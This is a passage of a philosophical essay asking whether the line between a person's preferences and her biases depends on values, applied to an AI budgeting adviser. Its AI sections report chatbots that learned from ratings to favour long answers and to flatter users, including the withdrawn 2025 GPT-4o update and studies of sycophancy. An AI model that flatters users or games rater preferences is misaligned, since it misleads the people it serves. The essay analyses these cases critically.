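Scientists choose all their concepts for some purpose. Thorell (2023), in *Health and Disease*, notes that even physicists study elementary particles because people value knowledge of what the universe is made of. If that were enough to make a concept depend on values, "electron" would be as value-laden as "mistake", and the argument would apply no more to bias than to any other scientific concept.

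Thorell answers by distinguishing values that lead us to study certain facts from values that the facts themselves depend on. She illustrates the first kind with an example from Kendler, Zachar and Craver. Someone inherits 20,000 books and can arrange them by author, subject, size or colour. No arrangement is the true one, and the best depends on what the owner wants to do with the books. But the books had their authors and sizes before anyone arranged them. Thorell thinks a scientific concept of disease can work the same way. Our interests may lead us to compare a woman's heart with those of other women her age, but how well it pumps does not depend on our interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about weeds. Plants count as weeds because people do not want them, yet a botanist can study each species as she would any other.

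We can apply this distinction to bias by keeping the question and the data the same, changing the values of the person answering, and seeing whether the answer changes. An economist may study present bias because she wants people to be comfortable in old age. If she stopped caring about old age, she might study something else, but the people in her data would still have reversed their preferences. But if she asks whether those people save too little, her values affect her answer as well as her interest in the question. A colleague who cared more about youth could accept all her data and still disagree with her answer.

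A naturalist could try to use Thorell's distinction to defend a value-free criterion. He could define an error as any departure from a person's earlier plan, admit that he chose this definition for a purpose, and point out that the facts then settle who is in error. This works for a technical term in psychology, and Thorell defends her view only for scientific concepts. It works less well for advice. People who classify the same things differently need not disagree about anything, but advisers who define error differently may act differently. If one judges a user by her plans and another by her present wishes, the first will pay into her pension and the second will book her flights. Each adviser has then answered her question about whether to change what she was doing by choosing a definition.

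The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed in 1961 that scientists should estimate how far something meets an ideal without endorsing the ideal. Alexandrova explains how this could work for well-being. A psychologist would say that if well-being means functioning well across a whole life, then happiness can harm it, rather than making the claim unconditionally. Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which definitions to investigate, because nobody can study them all. Psychologists mostly use pleasure, satisfaction with life or flourishing, but religious traditions offer others, such as knowledge of God.

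An adviser could follow Nagel and tell the user that her spending is an error if her later years matter as much as her present ones, and that saving is an error if they matter much less. Both statements could be true and might help her. But if she has asked the adviser to manage her money, it has to act on one of these two assumptions about her later years.

### Why value-laden does not mean arbitrary

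Alexandrova calls a scientific claim *mixed* if it is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation and the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. Her examples include the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. The claim that automatic enrolment raises participation in pension plans is not mixed, because counting participants requires no value judgement, but the claim that it reduces mistakes about saving is mixed, because someone first has to decide which decisions are mistakes.

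Evidence can still refute a mixed claim, because a researcher's values help to determine what she is measuring but not what she will find. She might find that people with long commutes were miserable before they started commuting. She might also find that automatic enrolment increases mistakes about saving, for example by leading people in debt to put money aside while they pay high interest.

Definitions do rule out some findings in advance. Alexandrova points out that a psychologist who measures well-being by satisfaction with life cannot find that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and one who measures it by pleasure cannot find that a tortured artist is doing well. An economist who defined every unkept saving plan as a mistake would never find that someone was right to abandon one. Other people need to know her definition before they can judge her results.

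Many everyday words also combine description with evaluation. Philosophers call the concepts they express "thick", and "cruel" is a standard example. Calling a man cruel for kicking a dog condemns him, but the word also has to fit what he did. If the dog turns out to have been attacking a child, most people will take the word back. Similarly, a friend who called the user's spending reckless would probably withdraw the criticism on learning that she had inherited a house and a large income.

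Facts therefore limit how people can use a thick concept, but they do not show that its evaluation is right. Cartwright could apply "drapetomania" only to slaves who ran away, not to just anyone he disliked, but he was still wrong to condemn them for running away.

Some mixed claims hold whichever reasonable values we start from, and Alexandrova suggests checking for this first. Measures of child well-being, for example, are meant to capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, outcomes that are good according to nearly every theory. When the values do conflict, she proposes that scientists and the people affected discuss them openly.

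Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure covered life expectancy and education as well as happiness. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova argues that the legitimacy of such research depends on openly making these judgements about what to include, together with the people concerned, rather than on finding the one true theory of well-being.

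Whether a claim involves values is also a separate question from whether it is objective. Alex Broadbent separates the two for health in *Health as a Secondary Property* (2019), which gives four possible positions. Naturalists usually hold that facts about health are value-free and objective, and normativists usually hold that they are neither. A third position is that they involve values but are still objective, because the values do not depend on what anyone thinks. Thorell names William Stempsey and Leon Kass as defenders of this view. Broadbent takes the fourth position, that facts about health are value-free but depend partly on us, much as colours depend on how our eyes respond to light. So showing that every claim about bias involves values would not show that such claims are merely subjective.

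### What "this is a bias" could mean

Suppose a friend tells the user, as a criticism, that her spring spending is a bias. Philosophers who disagree about the nature of values would understand this remark differently.

A moral realist thinks that some things are good or bad for people regardless of what anyone believes. She takes the friend to be claiming that the user spends in a certain way and would do better not to, and she thinks that claim is either true or false. If another friend disagrees, at least one of them is wrong. Everyone could be wrong, just as a whole society of slaveholders could be wrong about slaves running away. The realist's main difficulty is explaining how we find out which values are correct.

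A relativist thinks the remark is true or false only relative to some standard, such as the standard that a person's seventies matter as much as her thirties. The friend could still be mistaken, because the user might be saving enough by that standard. But two friends with different standards could both be right, which makes it hard to explain why they seem to disagree. The relativist can condemn Cartwright by her own standards, but she has to accept that his diagnosis was true by the planters' standards.

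An expressivist thinks the critical part of the remark expresses the friend's disapproval, or a resolve not to spend like that in the user's place, and doesn't describe anything. The user can still ask for reasons, correct the friend's figures, or point out that the friend spends the same way. The expressivist can also say that the spending would be a mistake even if everybody approved of it, since this expresses disapproval of the spending in that case too. Expressivists have more trouble explaining a sentence like "if her spending is a mistake, so is her sister's", which someone can say without disapproving of either woman.

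Some philosophers try to avoid these difficulties by comparing values with colours. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which right and wrong are secondary qualities, so that ethical claims can be true but are less objective than claims about shape. The friend's remark might then be true because of how people would respond to the user's spending if they saw it clearly. But someone would have to say which people, and what counts as seeing clearly.

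### What the argument establishes

The argument fails for false beliefs. Truth is the standard for a belief because of what believing is, so nobody has to choose that standard on ethical grounds. Values matter only when an adviser decides which beliefs to correct.

When someone chooses means that do not serve her ends, as with the cheap flight that needed an expensive taxi, an observer can judge the choice by her own aim. The observer cannot learn that aim from her behaviour without further assumptions, but "she wants to save money" is a claim about her psychology, and it can be true whether or not saving money is good for her. The argument therefore does not rule out a value-free criterion in such cases, provided that her aim is clear and none of her other aims counts in favour of what she did.

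The argument supports a stronger conclusion about preferences, though it still doesn't prove that a value-free criterion is impossible. If someone knows the relevant facts and chooses effective means, nobody has yet found a way to call what she wants a mistake without judging what is worth wanting. If her preferences conflict, facts can show that she cannot satisfy them all, but not which she should give up. A reductive naturalist may still be right that what is good for her is an ordinary fact. In that case, an adviser who called her spending a mistake could be stating a fact, but would also be making a value judgement.

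## What an AI can do if the line depends on values

When developers train chatbots, they already have to separate what people want from the mistakes people make. In one common method, raters pick the better of two answers to the same question. A program called a reward model learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to pick longer answers, the chatbot learns to write at length. The developer then has to decide whether people want long answers or are too easily impressed by them.

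### Correcting for length

Suppose raters prefer chatbot A's answers to chatbot B's by 2 to 1, and A's answers are usually 100 words longer. A statistician can use many comparisons to estimate how much length affects the raters' choices. If she finds that 100 extra words double an answer's odds of being picked, she divides A's odds by two and rates the chatbots as tied.

AlpacaEval, a test built by researchers at Stanford University, uses a correction of this kind. A language model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model. In 2024 the researchers reported that asking one chatbot for shorter or longer answers moved its score between 22.9% and 64.3%. Their correction estimates what each score would have been if the answers had been equally long. With it, the same requests moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

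The corrected ranking also agreed better with votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is a good factual reason for the correction, because the judge was meant to predict people's preferences and had given length more weight than they did. But it doesn't show that people gave length the right weight. Chatbot Arena has also published rankings that adjust its users' votes for length and formatting, and that adjustment needs a different justification.

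A preference for longer answers could rest on a false belief. A hurried rater may take length as a sign of accuracy, and under Bernheim's test her vote is a mistake if she would change it on learning that the extra paragraphs added nothing. But a student who wants every step of a proof may read both answers carefully and still prefer the longer one. Correcting for length removes its whole effect for both raters, which amounts to assuming that length is worth nothing to anyone.

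OpenAI has recently left more of this to its users. In October 2026 it published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the company dropped most of its detailed style rules and wants style to depend more on each user's preferences. The student would then get her long proof, but somebody still has to choose a default length for users who have never mentioned one.

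### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI said it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later said that people who tried the update before its release had liked it, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide which group's reaction to trust, and it initially chose the users'.

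Its remedy was to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it collects feedback. This still relies on users' reactions, but it gives more weight to what a user thinks later than to her pleasure on reading an answer. That is probably the right way to deal with flattery, but it is the same kind of choice as favouring the January plan over the spring holiday, and the ratings themselves can't justify it.

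Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues found in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, and in one of the experiments people discussed a quarrel from their own lives. Participants who received flattering answers became surer that they had been in the right and less willing to make up. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

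One part of this preference can be criticised without judging what is good for anyone. A chatbot that has heard one side of a quarrel has little evidence about who was at fault, so if it tells the user that she was right, it claims more than the evidence supports, and she may believe something false. The rest is harder to classify. A man who has just been to his brother's funeral may want to hear only kind things, and may know that he is hearing nothing else. If a developer trains the chatbot not to respond this way, the developer overrules him about what he wants from a conversation.

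Researchers also need to define flattery before they can measure it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic looked at how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. People also disagree about what a good answer on these subjects would be. A reader who thinks a chatbot should support a user's faith would probably count fewer of the spirituality conversations as flattery.

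The same difficulty affects a larger analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone with distorted beliefs, "inauthentic" value judgements, or actions out of line with their values. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these signs. This is a strong reason not to train on ratings alone, at least where distorted beliefs are concerned. But to call a value judgement inauthentic, the researchers already needed a way to tell it from a real one.

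### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The companies' published guidelines show how they try to handle such cases. OpenAI built its new Spec around five values and, as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the work within both. But instructions don't cover every case, so OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models also need to understand people's intentions and values.

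Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to the pension case. OpenAI does not want a model that follows instructions only literally, or one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should consider that the user might choose differently if she had more facts, saw consequences she had missed or took more time to think. It may raise these things with her, but it must not treat its prediction of her answer "as a decision the user has already made".

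This version of the reflective criterion requires the user herself to reflect. The adviser could show her three years of bank statements, but it could not move her money on the grounds that she would agree if she saw them.

The rule still depends on words that sort the user's wishes. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email, or who might realise that a choice that seems harder now better serves her "deeper commitments". The user finds saving harder than travelling. If the adviser takes this as a sign that saving is the deeper commitment, it has already decided the case. If it doesn't, it needs another way to tell which commitment is deeper. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that would be right for several reasons, and so give little guidance in hard cases. The same complaint seems to apply to the angry email, since hardly anyone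 thinks that angry emails express a person's deepest values.

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks its model to look past the literal instruction to the user's goals, and to respect her right to make decisions within her own purview. Anthropic is more direct about wellbeing, and does not want Claude to serve people's "short-term impulses" at the expense of their "long-term interests". That sounds uncontroversial only because the words "impulses" and "interests" already imply which should take priority. If we called the same two things "present enthusiasms" and "distant worries", the advice would sound backwards.

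Anthropic uses people's considered wishes mainly to judge whether it is all right for them to rely on Claude, which depends a good deal on whether they would endorse doing so on reflection. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour the user's autonomy over their welfare. When Claude has to judge what is good for someone, Anthropic refers it to "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in a person's life, and does not claim that this approach is free of values.

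Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as one about character. The gap is smaller in the pension case, because both companies would let the adviser speak up and neither would readily let it move the money without being asked. They differ more over what it may say. An adviser following OpenAI's passage would try to help the user think, while one following Anthropic's could more easily tell her that it was worried about her old age.

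Neither document guarantees that a model will follow it. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines, using the developers' models as judges. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

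### Declaring the assumption

An adviser could tell the user which assumption it is making. When she first asks it to look after her budget, it might explain that it follows her plans when they conflict with her spending, unless she tells it otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't distinguish a bias from a value gives a good reason for doing this, because the adviser has to make some assumption whether or not it tells her.

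If the AI declares an assumption, she can reject it. A regulator could also compare the assumptions of different products, and might find that every adviser sold by a pension company relies on the January plan, while every adviser sold by a travel company relies on the spring one. The economists who set out the axioms of welfare want their colleagues to declare their assumptions in much the same way.

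But declaring a value doesn't justify it. The pension company could announce on its first screen that it thinks everyone ought to save 15% of their income, and then press every user to do so. Few people read such screens. A declaration can also be too vague to reject. Both the saver and the traveller could agree with "we put your long-term interests first", for example.

### Reporting the pattern and the judgement separately

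Ereshefsky thinks medicine could handle its hardest disputes without defining disease. He proposes that doctors and researchers split each claim in two. A *state description* reports the condition of a person's body or mind, such as the amount of calcium in the tissues of a patient with a form of gout, and avoids words like "normal", "natural" and "dysfunction". A *normative claim* then states openly whether people want the condition or want to be rid of it. He would leave everyday speech alone. Biologists already do something similar with "species", a word they disagree about. In technical work they explain what they mean by it, and then they barely need the word itself.

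Separating facts from values would clarify the dispute over deafness, because people who argue about whether it is a disease may agree about how the ear works and disagree only about whether to change it.

An adviser could drop the word "bias" in the same way. It might report that each January for the last three years the user planned to pay £600 into a pension, but by June she had paid in nothing and spent about £600 on travel. Separately, it might say that it thinks she would be better off saving some of that money. She can check the report against her bank statements and reject the opinion without disputing the figures. Separating fact from opinion in this way would also have made Cartwright's diagnosis of runaway slaves much less persuasive.

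Ereshefsky accepts the objection that no description is free of values. Biologists long described sperm as active and eggs as passive, and the words "able-bodied" and "disabled" suggest a ranking before anyone argues for one. He replies that we can still label the value judgements we notice in state descriptions. That seems a fair answer about wording, but for an adviser, choosing which facts to include is a bigger problem. A report that gives the pension shortfall but leaves out how happy the user was in Portugal could be accurate in every word and still push her towards saving.

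The split also leaves open what the adviser should do next. Ereshefsky faces a similar gap, because many conditions that people dislike aren't medical. He suggests that a condition is medical if a society's division of labour assigns it to health workers. AIs have no settled division of labour yet. Perhaps the nearest thing is the job the user hired the AI to do, so a budgeting adviser has more reason to mention her pension than a translation program does.

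### Asking and waiting for consent

The adviser could also make a proposal and do nothing until the user agrees. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross, who work on the economics of risk, picture the economist as a consultant to a client who has chosen to hand over a decision. In their approach, the consultant estimates the client's attitude to risk from simple choices in a laboratory, where she should face fewer distractions. He then uses the estimate to judge her choice of insurance or investments. She has asked him to look for mistakes, and he may conclude that she has made one.

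Asking for consent can work well even with people who keep putting things off. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi tested a plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agreed in advance to save part of each future pay rise. At one company, an adviser offered it to people who had not accepted his suggestion to start saving more straight away. Of these, 78% joined, and over 40 months their average saving rate rose from 3.5% of pay to 13.6%. Most stayed in the plan, though they could leave at any time, and nobody had to establish whether their earlier low saving was a bias.

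Some of them may have stayed through the same inertia that keeps other people out of pension plans, though. Someone also has to decide when to ask. The user would probably accept a plan like this in January and turn it down in the spring. If the adviser asks in January and lets her cancel at any time, she will end up following her spring preference. Making cancelling slow would hold her to her January choice instead. The adviser could ask her how slow to make it, but her answer may also change with the season.

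The flattery experiments suggest another weakness. People trusted the chatbot more when it told them they were right, so an adviser that needs consent could easily get it through flattery. Asking for consent also takes up the user's time. A user won't want to approve every small assumption about what she meant by "a cheap hotel", so the adviser will have to guess at those.

### Protecting her options

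Sugden judges institutions by the opportunities they give people, whether or not people use those opportunities consistently, so he would stop trying to find out which choice is correct. He can do this because he thinks a responsible person treats her past, present and future actions as her own, even those she now wishes she had not taken. On this view, the woman who plans in January and travels in spring is one person who has used her freedom twice. The adviser's job is to make sure she has good options both times, with honest prices and no needless charges for changing her mind.

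This is an attractive way to treat adults, and the adviser doesn't have to say which of her wishes is the real one. But the adviser may still have to compare them. If £600 grows by 4% a year after inflation, it will be worth about £2,370 in 35 years. If she spends it on a trip now, she gives up £2,370 worth of options at seventy, and if she pays it into a pension, she gives up £600 worth at thirty-five. To say which choice leaves her with more opportunity overall, someone has to decide how much the later options count, which was the original question about youth and age.

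Sugden's approach is also little help when someone else has engineered the choice. A supermarket that pumps a scent through the air to put shoppers in a buying mood seems to be doing something worse than a baker who puts his best cakes in the window. This difference is hard to explain if every choice is good for the chooser by definition. Addiction raises the same problem, since many addicts say they are failing to do what they want.

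The economists who formalised the axioms suggest a repair they call consumer autonomy. They still start from what people choose, but they would defer to a choice only if the person knows about every influence on it that the theorist considers irrelevant to her welfare. In symbols, this condition is 𝒞 ⊆ 𝒦, where 𝒞 is the set of irrelevant influences and 𝒦 is the set of things she knows about. Their example is a voter who supports a politician because he keeps seeing him on social media. The voter doesn't know that the politician's team has inflated these appearances, so we can't assume that his vote reflects what he cares about.

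A person needs to know what is influencing her choice, but that isn't enough, because someone fighting an addiction may know exactly what is influencing him. The economists therefore add that the person should accept the influence. They hope she can find out whether she does by considering her choice from several of the contexts in which she might make it. An AI adviser could help with little effort, for example by pointing out that she booked four of her last five trips within an hour of opening an airline's email. If this annoys her, she can block the emails. If she says she likes getting them and likes going on the trips, the adviser has nothing more to tell her about the influence.

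That is probably the most useful thing an adviser can do in ordinary cases, and it requires no view about pensions. But the adviser has to choose which influences to mention. Suppose a friend's photographs of Lisbon made her want to go. One designer might list the photographs with the airline's emails as irrelevant triggers, while another might say the photographs showed her what Lisbon was like. The economists admit that the theorist decides which influences count as irrelevant. Their approach still requires a value judgement, but about the causes of a choice rather than the choice itself, and people may find it easier to agree about the causes.

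### Settling the line in public

A default applies to many people until they each change it, so there is a case for deciding it together. Psychiatrists decide together what counts as a disorder, as they did with homosexuality in 1973. Their association now takes proposals for changes to its manual through a website and invites public comment before its governing bodies vote. A similar body for AI advisers could decide, for example, that an adviser may raise the subject of pension saving twice a year but may not move money without permission. It could do this without deciding whether putting off a pension is a mistake, and people who disagree about saving could all accept the rules.

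In a smaller effort in 2025, OpenAI selected prompts to which people might reasonably want different responses and showed participants four answers to each. It generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then compared their reasons with the principles in its Spec. This seems better than asking people to comment on a long document, because many of us find out what we think about a rule only when we see what it does.

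OpenAI also chose the prompts and answers and decided what to do with the results, so the exercise was closer to market research than to a vote. A procedure would have real authority only if someone other than the company made some of those decisions.

The harder objection is that a fair procedure can reach a bad result. If American psychiatrists had voted in 1952, they would almost certainly have kept homosexuality in the diagnostic manual. The 1973 decision to remove it is encouraging because the association could correct itself, but gay activists had to disrupt its meetings first, and people had lived with the consequences of the diagnosis for two decades. An unpopular minority is safer if the procedure sets only defaults that each user can change. That would protect the mosquito-net donor from neighbours who think she gives too much, but it would not protect an anorexic patient from herself,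 and some people would want a rule that did.

### Acting without knowing which reading is right

These options leave open what the adviser should do this spring. It can assign a probability to each reading of the user and choose the action that does best on average. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to the view that her delay is a bias and 0.4 to the view that she cares more about travel. It could enrol her in a pension or offer her a plan that she can decline. Its designers have scored each result, with 0 for leaving her alone.

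| Action | Delay is a bias (0.6) | Delay reflects her values (0.4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol her | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Offer a plan she can decline | +7 | −1 | 3.8 |

Enrolling her scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and the offer scores 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 1 = 3.8. If she has a bias, the offer is worth less than enrolment because she might turn it down, but if she has no bias, it does little harm. With these outcome scores, the offer is better than both enrolling her and doing nothing when the credence in a bias is between 0.125 and 0.7. The adviser can therefore choose sensibly without working out what she really wants.

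Watching her won't make the adviser surer if both readings predict the same behaviour. Suppose each gives a 90% chance that she will travel this spring. When she does, the adviser multiplies its credences of 0.6 and 0.4 by 0.9, to get 0.54 and 0.36, then divides by their total of 0.90, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. Watching her for thirty more springs wouldn't change them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about any two accounts of someone's preferences that predict the same acts, and a comment on it gives an everyday example. A man drinks coffee every morning, either because he wants it or because he would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. Every cup fits both accounts, but an AI should buy him more coffee if the first is true and help him cut down if the second is.

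Evidence changes the adviser's 0.6 credence in a bias only if it is more likely under one reading than the other. Suppose the user looks through her bank statements and says that she doesn't want another year like the last. If a biased saver would say this 80% of the time and a contented traveller 40% of the time, the adviser's credence in a bias rises to 0.48/0.64, or 0.75. Enrolment would then score 5.5 and the offer 5.0, so the adviser would enrol her. But the 80% and 40% depend on an assumption about how people's words relate to what they want. Someone who thought that contented travellers often feel guilty when they look at their bank statements could put both figures at 80%, and her remark would then leave the credence at 0.6.

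The scores also depend on values. The −8 is a judgement about how bad it is to put a person's money where she doesn't want it. A designer who cared more about people's right to run their own lives might make it −20, and enrolment would then score −2. Another, mainly worried about poverty in old age, might triple the scores for the case where she has a bias, from +10 to +30 for enrolment and from +7 to +21 for the other action. Enrolment would then score 14.8 and the other action 12.2.

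Even designers who agree about each column have to decide how to compare the two. The first column measures success by the woman's aims if she wants to save, and the second by her aims if she wants to travel. Nothing in her behaviour determines how to convert one scale to the other. If we halve every number in the second column, its order stays the same, but enrolment now scores 4.4 and the offer 4.0, so the adviser would move her money because of a choice of units.

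Designers can at least find out how much the result depends on that choice. If the other numbers stay the same, the offer wins as long as the second column keeps at least about 64% of its present weight. Two designers who disagree about the exact rate could therefore still agree to make the offer, provided that both give at least that much weight to leaving a contented traveller alone.
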